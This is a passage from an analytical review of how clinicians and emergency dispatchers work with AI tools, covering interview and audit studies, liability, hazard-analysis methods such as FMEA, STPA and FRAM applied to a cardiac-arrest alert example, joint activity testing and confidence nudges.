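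The score could also cause omission errors. It would do little harm if staff used it to decide which calls to open first, but more if they used it to decide which to leave unopened. If a model gave low scores to one in ten of the patients who now get an intensive care team, that would be one or two people a day. Staff now find these patients by opening calls that do not look urgent. An ordinary ambulance would still go to them, but the team might not.

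### What ambulance clinicians expect of AI

Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians in June and July 2025 about their work and about AI. Nineteen described how information deteriorates as it passes from caller to dispatcher to crew. One had several times responded to reports of abdominal pain and found the patient in cardiac arrest. AI that advised the crew based on the dispatcher's description would start from the same mistake.

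Nineteen of the 25 clinicians worried that AI would be inaccurate or invent information, and 15 that it would add to their mental load or distract them. Thirteen were concerned about the handling of patients' data, and 13 thought AI lacked the judgement and feel for a scene that the work requires. Eleven feared losing professional autonomy, nine feared over-reliance and fading skills, and nine asked who would be liable if AI-supported care went wrong. The counts include only concerns that came up in conversation, so a clinician who did not mention liability may still worry about it.

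From the interviews and earlier research, Hou and colleagues derive five principles for designers:

- Support the thinking that a team already shares, for example with one display of the patient's trends for everyone, and keep the radio and telephone as separate channels.
- Help with all three levels of situation awareness, by using sound so that eyes stay on the patient, by giving the clinical reasons for an assessment and by showing trends.
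- Preserve professional autonomy by presenting AI as a consultant that clinicians can overrule, and withdraw its guidance as they gain experience.
- Adapt to how busy the crew is, with no prompts at all during a cardiac arrest or major trauma and more active help on minor calls.
- Plan for failure, with core functions that work without a connection and accuracy above 99.9% for drug doses.

The principles are sensible, but two of them conflict. The second is that when clinicians are likely to have tunnel vision, software should alert them to things they have overlooked. The fourth rules out prompts during a cardiac arrest, which is when tunnel vision is most likely. The interviews do not show which principle is better, so a designer would have to test both.

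The evidence for the fourth principle is also inconsistent. Hou and colleagues justify it by stating that clinicians rarely imagined using AI while assessing and treating patients at the scene. But in their table, ten of the 11 uses that clinicians suggested, including checking doses, interpreting heart tracings and suggesting diagnoses, fall in those stages.

Clinicians may have suggested so many uses because the interviewers had asked them to imagine AI that was 100% accurate. Nobody would need to check such a tool, so their enthusiasm for a dose checker does not show they would want one that is sometimes wrong. Most of the clinicians had used AI for learning or writing, and only six mentioned using it for ambulance work. The interviews are good evidence about the work a tool would have to fit, but weaker evidence about what would happen once crews had one.

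### Two early tools in real clinics

*Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 field study by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, examined the use of Sepsis Watch at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina. The software estimated the risk of sepsis for patients in the emergency department. Specialist nurses elsewhere in the hospital monitored the scores and telephoned the emergency doctors about patients at high risk.

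The nurse's official job was to pass on a warning, but that meant calling a busy doctor about a patient whom the doctor had seen and the nurse had not, because of a score that neither could fully explain. Hospital custom also made it awkward for a nurse to appear to tell a doctor the diagnosis. The nurses learned to read the patient's notes before calling and to choose their timing and words carefully. Elish and Watkins called this repair work because it mended the relationships and routines that the tool had disrupted.

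Sepsis Watch could work because the nurses did this, but their work did not appear in the software's design or performance figures. A hospital that copied the software without nurses who had the time and standing to make the calls might get the same scores but far less benefit. Managers who saw only short phone calls in the records might also think somebody already busy could do the task.

In *A human-centered evaluation of a deep learning system deployed in clinics*, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied software used in Thailand to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Nurses at 11 clinics took the photographs. They had previously sent them to a specialist, and patients could wait weeks for a result. The software could give one within minutes, and in earlier tests it had performed about as well as specialists.

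The developers had reasonably designed the software to reject photographs too poor to judge. But many clinics had no room they could darken properly, and the software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs in its first six months. The study's rules required patients with rejected photographs to see a specialist at another hospital, which for some meant a long journey and lost wages. Nurses were frustrated when the software rejected a photograph in which they could see no sign of disease. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because the patients might have to travel unnecessarily. Slow internet connections also delayed results while patients queued.

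The failure in Thailand came from a combination of the lighting, the threshold for rejecting photographs and the rule on referrals. An accuracy test that excluded unusable photographs would have missed it. Someone who saw only the falling number of participants could also have taken the nurses' advice to patients for resistance to AI.

### The work of checking

More recent interviews concern tools that staff use every day. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses*, interviewed 34 nurses in China between November 2025 and March 2026. The nurses used early-warning scores, decision support and smart infusion pumps at the hospital, as well as chatbots they chose themselves. Many said AI saved time. One nurse could get an outline for a document in a minute or two instead of writing it from scratch.

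The nurses also described new work that AI created. Chatbots invented references and gave inaccurate information about drugs, so nurses had to check the output. Warning systems raised false alarms, which nurses had to investigate. Some nurses entered the same data twice because the AI platform and the hospital's older system did not exchange it. One nurse said that AI had taken away none of her responsibilities and had added the duty of watching it for faults. Others said that managers had come to expect more polished documents because AI made them easier to produce.

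*Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 22 nurses at two Shanghai emergency departments. Most said that AI triage and monitoring reduced their workload, and most also checked the results by hand. One repeated any measurement that the monitoring system flagged as abnormal. Another felt like an engineer when adjusting the system's settings after false alarms.

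These accounts are compatible, because a tool can shorten one task and create another. Whether staff gain time overall depends on how long a check takes and how many outputs need one. If AI triage saves a nurse two minutes per patient and each check takes one minute, checking every patient's result halves the saving. If one result in five is doubtful and takes another five minutes to resolve, the saving disappears.

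Neither study measured time, so neither can show whether nurses gained or lost time overall. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the answers according to a theory that divides features of a job into demands and resources, so they were likely to find both. In Shanghai, head nurses helped select and recruit the participants, who may have been reluctant to criticise equipment that their department had chosen.

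Hospitals add to the work of checking AI output when they require staff to document it. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* (Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules at a Romanian university hospital where software warns nurses that a patient may be getting worse. The nurse must document that a person verified the output before acting on it, and record the tool's name and version. If the warning changes the patient's care, the nurse must also note that the patient was told about the AI. An implausible warning requires an incident report.

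These duties make errors easier to investigate later, but they take time. The nurses reviewed an average of 4.3 alerts a shift. If the paperwork took three minutes per alert, it would take about 13 minutes a shift, or an hour and a half on a ward with 30 alerts.

### Responsibility without control

A triage nurse in Shanghai told Chen and colleagues that the AI made her feel more like a doctor, but that she lacked a doctor's authority when it came to taking responsibility. An American paramedic told Hou and colleagues that if AI recommended the wrong protocol, the paramedic would still be liable for following it.

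In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), Tom Lawton, Phillip Morgan and colleagues from York and Bradford argued that a clinician who approves a treatment recommended by software may be legally accountable for the result without understanding how the software reached its recommendation or having much practical control over it. They compared the clinician to a heat sink, the metal part that draws heat away from a computer's processor, because the clinician draws blame away from the companies and managers who built and chose the system. Elish had earlier used the term "moral crumple zone" for a similar arrangement, in which the nearest person absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure.

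One reasonable objection to this argument is that doctors already take responsibility for decisions based on laboratory tests they could not perform themselves. Patients also benefit when one identifiable person is accountable, and accountability may make clinicians more careful about automated advice. But laboratory staff usually know how often their tests are wrong, and a doctor can often repeat a test that gives a surprising result, whereas recalculating a surprising risk score will produce the same number. Holding clinicians responsible is most justified when they have the time, information and authority to reject the output.

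Tănase and colleagues explain that nurses keep a personal duty of care and documentation under Romanian law even when an algorithm makes a recommendation. The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for hospitals that use high-risk medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The Romanian hospital therefore wrote its own rules in anticipation of the law.

The nurses there rated their legal risk from using AI at 64 out of 100 on average. Those who had taken a course on AI rules and data protection rated it at 59, and the others at 68. The odds that a nurse followed all the hospital's rules were about 40% lower for every ten additional points of perceived risk. It is unclear whether feeling at risk led nurses to break rules, since those who do not know the rules may both worry more and break them more often.

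### What people say and what they do

In interviews, clinicians commonly say that they always check AI and that the decision remains theirs. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 doctors training in general practice in Germany between March and June 2026. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week. Fourteen said that the doctor keeps the authority to decide, and one said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer. Only three acknowledged a case where AI had strongly influenced them or nearly did.

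Experiments are less reassuring. Physicians in Pakistan did markedly worse when a chatbot's advice contained planted errors, even after 20 hours of training, and nurses in Ohio could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The German trainees may still have been honest, because doctors usually learn only about the errors they catch. For example, a trainee who asks an AI 2,000 questions a year, receives 100 wrong answers and notices 70 of them will remember catching 70 errors and have no way to count the other 30.

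The trainees' methods of checking answers also differ in reliability. Twelve compared the answers with guidelines or standard reference works, which can expose an error that the doctor would not have recognised. Nine relied on their own knowledge. As one pointed out, this works only if the doctor knows enough to notice the mistake, and doctors often ask the AI because they lack that knowledge. Six questioned the AI further, which may produce a correction or a more persuasive version of the same error.

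Nine trainees used AI to confirm an opinion they had already formed. Doctors who think first can compare the AI's answer with their own, but including the suspected diagnosis in the question may make the AI more likely to agree. A partly different group of nine described a false sense of security, and one noticed feeling it when the AI suggested the same idea they had just had. Several trainees thought general practitioners were especially easy to influence because they often work without a colleague to consult.

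General practitioners can also see the patient again, which participants in the experiments could not do. Interviews cannot establish whether they do so on a busy day. The German study included no observation of consultations, so nobody compared what the trainees said with what they did.

The Romanian study did compare the two, at least for paperwork. Auditors examined ten alerts for each of 87 nurses, all from before the nurses knew about the research. Seventy-four nurses met the requirement to document that a person had verified the output, but only 44 met all five of the hospital's rules. The hospital assigns a limited number of nurses on each ward to document responses to alerts, and all 87 had this role, so other staff might have done worse.

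The audit also adds to the evidence that staff under-report problems with AI. In 148 of the 870 cases, the warning conflicted with normal vital signs or with the nurse's own view of the patient. Sixty-one nurses had at least one such case, and 23 of them failed to report one or more of these conflicts.

The nurses' own accounts matched or understated how well they followed these rules. In the questionnaire, 62% said that they routinely reported implausible warnings, and 62% of those who had received one in the audited cases had reported it every time. Only 40% said that they routinely recorded telling patients about the AI, but 78% of those who had to do so in the audited cases had done it every time.

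People can remember whether they filed a report much more easily than whether a risk score changed how worried they were about a patient. The audit could not measure the score's influence either, because a nurse who examined the patient for ten minutes and one who glanced at the screen could both have written that they had verified the warning.

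## Methods for finding failures before deployment

Designers can look for a tool's problems before staff depend on it, whereas audits, interviews and incident reports uncover them afterward. In a hazard analysis, a team works through a design on paper and asks what could go wrong at each point. In joint activity testing, people handle prepared cases with and without the software, and researchers measure how well they do each way. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, report that developers of machine-learning products seldom use established hazard analysis methods.

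The methods are easier to compare on a single example. Suppose an emergency call centre plans to install software like Copenhagen's, which listens to each call and alerts the dispatcher when it suspects a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher can dismiss the alert, or accept it, send an ambulance and talk the caller through chest compressions. All ratings and numbers for this call centre are illustrative.

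### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), people from several professions list the steps in a process and the ways each step could fail. They rate each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for how severe its effects would be, how likely it is to occur and how hard it would be to notice in time. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest numbers first. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) trace the method to the aerospace and car industries and its use in health care to the early 1990s.

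A team at the call centre might produce this list:

| Step | Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher judges the alert | Dismisses a true alert | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |
| Software receives the call | Overloaded server leaves the call unanalysed | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Dispatcher coaches the caller | Starts compression instructions late | 8 | 5 | 3 | 120 |
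| Alert appears on screen | Another window covers it | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Software scores the call | Raises a false alert | 3 | 9 | 2 | 54 |

Dismissing a true alert gets 9 for severity because the patient may die, and 7 for detection because nobody reviews dismissed alerts during the call. But if one team member persuaded the others to give detection a 6, the risk priority number would drop to 216 and tie with the server failure.

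Multiplying the scores is unsound because they are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues give the example of two failures that both score 192, one with a severity of 3 (3 × 8 × 8) and the other with a severity of 8 (8 × 3 × 8). Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first score and 24 to the second.

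*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) gives a more alarming example from lung radiotherapy at an English cancer centre. Coaching a patient's breathing when it was not needed scored 400, the highest on the list. Treating the wrong patient scored 40, because staff considered it rare and easy to catch. When the researchers ranked failures by severity first, treating the wrong patient moved into the top four and unnecessary coaching dropped out of the top ten. Hospitals also disagree about which scores need action. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of children's hospital care, lists thresholds for high risk from 65 to 212.5, although the rating scales differ too. In the call centre, the lower threshold would flag four of the five failures and the higher one only two.

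### FMEA of clinical AI

Researchers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) three times on the Radiation Planning Assistant, software from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas that outlines organs and tumours on a scan and designs a radiotherapy plan. The first analysis covered one type of plan for cervical cancer and found 68 failure modes. The second covered more of the process and found 290, of which 126 could occur only because of the automation.

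For the third, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, used four language models to look for failures that the earlier teams had missed. The models suggested 190. The researchers discarded 44 as vague or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones. They then rated these themselves, and only three scored above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study. All three concerned people's roles:

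- users skip a quality check because they assume that the software has done it (8 × 5 × 9 = 360);
- each member of staff assumes that a colleague is checking (8 × 4 × 8 = 256);
- nobody has the job of checking the outlines (6 × 4 × 8 = 192).

The second analysis had already listed skipped quality checks, but with excessive trust in the software as the cause. Nair and colleagues count their skipped checks as a new failure because the cause is confusion over who is responsible. This distinction is useful to designers because a clear rota might fix the confusion but would do little about excessive trust. The number of failures a team finds therefore depends partly on how finely it categorizes them.

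The models were much less helpful at setting priorities. Their ranking agreed with the experts' barely more often than chance (a concordance of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance). Two groups of users in South Africa found several of the new failures plausible but had not encountered most of them in practice, and said the way they divided duties made the top three unlikely. No analysis of later incidents has shown whether the experts or the models ranked the risks better.

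An FMEA can also rest on a mistaken belief about how people behave. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* presents a simplified analysis in which AI is one step in a clinical process. It rates the failure in which a doctor misinterprets a case because the AI output was faulty at 6 for occurrence, 10 for severity and 2 for detection, a product of 120. A detection score of 2 means the analysts expected somebody to notice almost always. That expectation is doubtful, because inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment usually went wrong when the suggestion they saw was wrong. If the analysts had rated detection at 8, the product would have been 480, twice the highest product in their table.

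### What a ranked list misses

False alerts come last in the call centre's list because each one does little harm and the dispatcher soon finds out that the patient is breathing. But a dispatcher who has seen many false alerts is more likely to dismiss a true one, which is the failure at the top of the list. A team that starts from the top might train dispatchers to take alerts seriously and do nothing about the false alerts.

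Listing failures in separate rows also hides common causes. Suppose the server is overloaded 2% of the time and dispatchers are too rushed to question callers properly 5% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 0.1% of the time. But a heatwave that brings a surge of calls will cause both, so they could coincide up to 2% of the time, or 20 times as often, and the software would fail when dispatchers most needed it.

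Fixing the failure in one row can make the failure in another worse. If the team lowers the alert threshold so that the software misses fewer arrests, it will also raise more false alerts, and users may eventually dismiss more alerts. Ahmed and colleagues describe the same pattern in several professions. For instance, when designers add explanations to make an AI system more transparent, the extra reading tires users and leads them to accept its advice more readily.

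### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, set out the steps. The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death, and which hazardous states could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back. For the call centre, it would contain the following links:

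| Controller | What it controls | Actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Dispatchers and the software team | Write the rule on following alerts; decide staffing | Response times and complaints |
| Software team | Alert software | Set the threshold; install updates | Number of alerts; faults that dispatchers report |
| Alert software | What the dispatcher sees | Show an alert | The dispatcher's click to accept or dismiss |
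| Dispatcher | Caller and ambulance crews | Give compression instructions; send a crew | The caller's answers; radio messages from the crew |

The table already shows that the software team receives no information about which patients were in cardiac arrest, so it cannot tell whether dispatchers were right to dismiss an alert.

The analysts next take each action and ask whether harm could follow if it is absent, given wrongly, mistimed, or stopped too soon or continued too long:

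| Action | Absent | Given wrongly | Mistimed | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software shows an alert | The server is overloaded, and the dispatcher takes the blank screen as reassurance | The patient is breathing, and the alert draws the last free crew away from a real arrest | The alert appears after the dispatcher has decided that the patient fainted | The alert disappears while the dispatcher is typing the address |
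| Dispatcher gives compression instructions | The dispatcher has dismissed a true alert | The patient is breathing normally, and the compressions cause injury | The dispatcher finishes all the other questions first | The caller mistakes gasping for breathing, and the dispatcher tells them to stop |
| Software team raises the threshold | False alerts continue until dispatchers ignore them all | The software misses more arrests | The threshold changes in mid-shift, and dispatchers interpret alerts by the old one | Does not apply, because this is a single act |

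Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose a patient in cardiac arrest receives no compressions although the software raised an alert. The dispatcher may have seen the alert and believed it was false, or the alert may never have reached the screen. The dispatcher may have given instructions that the caller could not hear because the line was bad, or the caller may have heard them but been unable to move the patient off a bed. Only the missing alert and the bad line involve a technical fault. The first explanation leads the analysts back to the false alerts, which ranked last in the FMEA.

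*Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a laboratory test reminder that stops working because a drug's code has changed. The hospital's IT team may believe that another group has updated the rule, and may also take the absence of reminders as a sign that all is well.

Thomas and colleagues applied STPA to clinical alerts and other decision support in the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system. They list 13 unsafe actions in their summary and more in an appendix, and trace them to seven weaknesses in the organisation. Three or four people managed thousands of rules. Detailed logs disappeared after 30 days, so the team had difficulty diagnosing a fault in a rule it had installed earlier. When hospitals investigated harm to patients, the results did not reach the people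 who maintained the rules. Alerts about serious drug interactions could look the same as alerts about trivial ones.

Most of this concerns the organisation around the software, which an FMEA of the bedside steps would probably have left out. But the analysts built many of their scenarios from interviews with staff, so some describe problems staff already knew about. The report also does not compare the scenarios with later incidents. In one scenario, an overloaded server skips its checks without alerting anyone, much as happened in Copenhagen. The Copenhagen trial took place years before the analysis, so it shows that the scenario is realistic but not that STPA can predict failures.

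*From Silos to Systems* (2024) tested System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on three kinds of machine learning, including models that generate text, and found that the main steps still applied with a few adaptations. One advantage for crisis centres is that STPA does not require an estimate of how often a failure happens. A centre that sees one major flood in 20 years has no sound basis for such an estimate. The drawback is that STPA produces a long list of unsafe actions with no order of priority.

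### FRAM

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) focuses on ordinary work. According to *Where the rubber meets the road*, staff constantly adjust how they work, and most of these adjustments turn out well. A few turn out badly, and people call those errors only in hindsight. An analyst therefore starts from how work is actually done and describes each activity, or function, by six aspects. *Exploring interdependencies, vulnerabilities, gaps and bridges in care transitions* notes that a function can also be something a technical system does automatically, so the software's analysis of a call would have its own description.

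For the dispatcher's function of deciding whether a patient is in cardiac arrest, the aspects might be:

- Input, which starts the function: the caller's description of the patient.
- Output, which it produces: a decision that leads to compression instructions and an urgent ambulance.
- Precondition, which must hold beforehand: a working line and a caller who can see the patient.
- Resource, which it uses: the dispatcher's attention, and the alert if there is one.
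- Control, which guides it: the list of questions and the rule on following alerts.
- Time, which limits it: the minutes that the patient can survive, and the other calls waiting.

The analyst then links the functions. The output of one may be the input, resource or precondition of another, so a variation in the first affects the second. Suppose a caller on a noisy street takes 20 seconds longer than usual to explain the problem. The software needs the same words, so its alert comes 20 seconds late. By then the dispatcher is typing the address and does not look at the alert for another 30 seconds. The colleague at the next desk, who would usually point out the alert, is on a break. The compressions start 50 seconds late, although everyone worked normally and the server never failed. An FMEA table would have no row for this delay, because each cause is an everyday event.

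FRAM can also reveal changes that nobody planned. The designers intended the alert to be a resource. After some months, a dispatcher who has found it reliable may start waiting for it before giving instructions, which turns it into a precondition. Every late or missing alert then delays treatment. The written procedure stays the same, so a manager reading it would not see the change.

*Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* lists health care studies that have applied FRAM to sepsis care, medication, handovers and patient discharge. In one study, time pressure and interruptions led staff to skip double-checks of medication or do them superficially. The same pressures would affect anyone who has to check AI output. In *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, which is closer to AI, researchers observed wound care 28 times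 and built a FRAM model to decide what a robotic assistant should be able to do.

These models explain how work varies, but they do not produce a list of predicted failures to compare with later incidents. They also depend on what staff are willing to reveal. In Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, a consultant describes intensive care nurses who sometimes gave urgent medication without a prescription when no doctor was available, which software based on the official rules would have blocked. The researchers thought that software could record this and ask a doctor to approve it afterwards, but the nurses were uncomfortable telling managers, who they thought would ban the practice.

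### Networks and constraints

Two other methods represent the system as a network. In EAST Broken Links, which Neville Stanton and Catherine Harvey developed, analysts map the links between tasks, between people or devices, and between pieces of information. They then break each link in turn and ask what would happen. Stanton and Harvey demonstrated the method on a naval exercise in which a low-flying jet simulates a missile attacking a ship. They broke 19 links between people or devices and 12 between tasks, and identified 137 possible risks. They also found that measures to protect the jet increased the risk to the ship. In the call centre, analysts could break the link between two neighbouring dispatchers to see who would still learn of an alert that one of them had dismissed.

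The Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS), by Clare Dallat, Paul Salmon and Natassia Goode, adds a further round of questions. Analysts first identify the risks in each task, then ask how each risk would affect linked tasks. For instance, if the software team installs an update late, dispatchers may be judging alerts from a model they believe has already been corrected. Dallat and colleagues first applied the method to organised outdoor activities. The second round can find problems that a ranked list misses, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 tasks, five risks in each and three links from each task, analysts would have 300 effects to consider.

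Cognitive work analysis describes a job's demands and limits but leaves open the exact steps people take. An analyst studying an ambulance call centre would list its purposes (saving lives and sharing out ambulances fairly), the information and equipment available, the decisions to be made, the possible ways of making them, and who or what could make each one. For example, the dispatcher, the software or a colleague who overhears the call might recognise a cardiac arrest. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* argues that the best choice among them depends on the circumstances, so designers should let work move between people and machines. That suits a crisis centre, where nobody can write a procedure for every event. But the paper offers the method as a starting point for discussion, and the analysis doesn't give a safety team a list of faults to fix.

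### Whether hazard analysis predicts real failures

The best test would be to record a team's predictions before a tool goes live and compare them with what later goes wrong. Two studies came fairly close to doing this, though neither was about AI.

Shebl and colleagues asked two teams at two London teaching hospitals to list the ways that the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, could fail. The researchers then looked up 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' database. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them (59%). Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident, which neither team had listed. The teams' estimates of how often failures happen bore little relation to how often staff reported them.

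Gilmore and Rowbottom compared the 36 failure modes their team had identified for lung radiotherapy with 38 reported incidents. The team had foreseen 25 of the incidents (66%). Of the other 13, nine were delays or problems with appointment times, and two were failures to take a weekly image.

Across both studies, the teams had foreseen 38 of 60 incidents (63%), which probably overstates how well the method works. In the antibiotic study, all the incidents happened before the teams met or at about that time, and the radiotherapy list started from earlier risk assessments, so some team members may have been remembering problems rather than predicting them. A vague failure mode also matches more incidents than a precise one. "Staff make a mistake with the dose" would cover dozens of different events without helping anyone prevent them. Neither study counted how many of the predicted failures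 would never happen.

Incident reports are also an imperfect standard, since staff leave out many events. But staff did report omitted doses, so under-reporting does not excuse the teams for overlooking them. Both teams mapped the main steps correctly but missed that a step might not happen at all. An analyst of the call centre could make the same mistake by listing many ways to mishandle an alert and forgetting the cardiac arrests that trigger no alert.

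Analysts also disagree with one another. The two antibiotic teams worked in the same hospital group and described similar steps, but they identified different failures and gave them very different scores. In the radiotherapy study, colleagues' ratings differed by more than five points out of ten on at least one of the three scales for half of the 34 failure modes on the initial list. They settled their differences at a meeting, but their agreement does not show that the scores are right.

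Few studies have directly compared the newer methods. Adam Hulme, Paul Salmon and colleagues tested STPA, EAST Broken Links and Net-HARMS in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors and Ergonomics*. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods showed only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no significant difference between them. The researchers measured validity against expert judgement, so even a good score would not have shown that a method predicts accidents.

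The other obstacle is the work involved. The radiotherapy analysis took 29.5 hours of staff time, or about 49 minutes per failure mode. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite a larger one that took 258 hours for 409 failure modes, about 38 minutes each. At those rates, analyzing 290 failure modes, the number in the second analysis of the Radiation Planning Assistant, would take 180 to 240 hours. That is little compared with the work of developing medical software, but a small ambulance service would struggle to repeat it after every update.

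Both studies conclude that hospitals should not rely on such an analysis alone. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failure modes to their list after reading the incident reports. A new AI tool has no local incident reports yet, so designers need another source of evidence about how people will use it.

### Joint activity testing

Joint activity testing measures how often a dispatcher would follow a wrong alert, which hazard analysts have to guess. Morey, Rayo and Woods began developing the method in 2020. The Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory's *Concepts & Methods* reports that the lab has used it in health care and intelligence analysis.

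Designers can remove some faults before they involve any participants. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) lists 14 rules of thumb for software that has to work with people. The rules support five things a team must do: detect events, make sense of them, adapt, see a problem from other perspectives and coordinate. According to Ohio State University, Rayo thinks a design that follows the rules will probably still need testing before use.

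For the call centre, a test would go as follows:

1. The researchers run the software on recorded calls for which the ambulance service knows what was wrong with the patient.
2. They choose calls from the whole range of the software's performance. Some are arrests that it scored as very likely and harmless faints that it scored as very unlikely. Others are calls on which it was undecided, and others are calls on which it was badly wrong in either direction.
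3. Dispatchers judge some calls with the software and some without it. The researchers vary which calls come with the software, so that they can compare judgements of the same call without anyone hearing it twice.
4. For each call, the dispatcher rates from 0 to 10 how worried they are that the patient is in cardiac arrest.
5. The researchers subtract the average rating for other calls from the average rating for arrests, and report the result separately for each range of the software's performance.

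The results might look like this:

| Software's performance on the calls | Gap in ratings without software | Gap in ratings with software | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 |
| Middling | 3.0 | 3.2 | +0.2 |
| Poor | 5.0 | 0.5 | −4.5 |

If 90% of live calls fell in the strong range, 8% in the middling and 2% in the poor, the average change would be an improvement of 1.7 points. A manager who saw only this average would buy the software, but the last row shows that dispatchers who were very good at telling arrests from other calls unaided almost lost that ability when the software was badly wrong. The experiment with nurses in Ohio found a similar loss.

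Ohio State University's licensing page, *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describes graphs that plot the joint performance of people and machine against the difficulty of the cases. A gentle slope suggests that the team will cope with somewhat harder cases than the researchers tried. A sudden drop shows brittleness, which means that performance collapses beyond a certain point. The developers hope to use the graphs to anticipate cases outside the test. This is reasonable for cases that are harder in the same way, such as calls on a noisier phone line. It is much less safe for a new kind of problem, such as a caller using a translation app, because the test doesn't show where that call belongs on the graph.

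### Limits of testing, and the case against patches

In their AI Frontiers article, Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge that their method needs careful planning and expertise, and is slower and more expensive than an automated test of the software alone. They are writing software and a step-by-step guide so that other researchers can run simpler versions of the method earlier in development, while changes are still cheap. Most of the group's studies have had 20 to 30 participants, which a hospital or large call centre could manage, though the experiment with nurses had 462.

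For a fixed budget, a tester would often learn more by adding patient cases than by adding participants. Testing hundreds of nurses on ten cases gives a very precise average response to those cases but no information about an eleventh. With three or four cases in each range, one unusual patient can determine the result.

Like the mammography experiments, a test with prepared cases has to include rare events more often than they normally occur. At Copenhagen's rate of cardiac arrests, a dispatcher would have to take about 1,500 calls to encounter ten. The test also ends before dispatchers learn from hundreds of false alerts to stop responding. It could therefore have shown that the software helps dispatchers who pay attention to it, but missed the weak response to alerts that the trial found. *Four Aspirations for Evaluating AI-Infused Technologies*, by Morey, Jalaeian and colleagues, lists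 naturalistic evaluation as one of its four aims, and a short session with recorded calls is far from naturalistic.

Morey, Rayo and Woods argue against relying on patches to fix the faults that tests reveal. Every test misses some weaknesses, so a list of corrected faults doesn't show how many remain, and a patch can create new ones. For example, if the call centre's software does badly with elderly callers and the developers retrain it on more calls from that group, it may do worse with children. Dispatchers who had learned to be careful with its scores for elderly callers would then be careful with the wrong callers.

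Correcting known faults has made many technologies safer. Correcting a medical tool can also reduce harm by making it wrong about fewer patients, provided the developer tests the corrected version on the full range of cases and not only on the ones that failed. The three researchers do not oppose corrections, but they want evaluations to concentrate on whether people can recognise and recover from unforeseen failures, because some will always remain.

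They also call testing people and AI together the only reliable way at present to predict a tool's effects in real use. Their experiments support only the weaker claim that tests of the software alone are unreliable. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to publish a prediction from a joint activity test and then check it in live service, for instance by randomly hiding some alerts as the Copenhagen researchers did. The article gives no such comparison, though it reports that every test so far has revealed significant weaknesses and that organisations used the results to accept, reject or further develop their tools.

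## Design changes and how well they work

When people in a test follow a tool's mistakes or ignore its correct warnings, designers can change what the tool displays and when, how staff train, or who checks the output. Each change has a drawback, usually added time or the loss of some of the benefit of correct advice. Researchers have tested changes to displays much more often than changes to teams.

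### Confidence signals

A confidence signal tells users how likely a piece of advice is to be right, so they can focus on checking doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested one with 72 physicians already trained to use language models. Each physician had six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

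One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting them. A line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. A traffic light beside each recommendation showed the average confidence that three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) assigned to it. The light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange if it was in between.

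Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The researchers tested the stated accuracy and the traffic light together, so the result does not show which of them helped.

This gain is about half the 14-point loss in the earlier trial with planted errors, but we can't calculate what share of the loss the nudge recovered. The earlier trial compared physicians who received flawed advice with physicians who received unaltered advice. In the nudge trial, both groups received flawed advice, so we don't know how many points these physicians lost because of the errors. The two trials also used different versions of ChatGPT.

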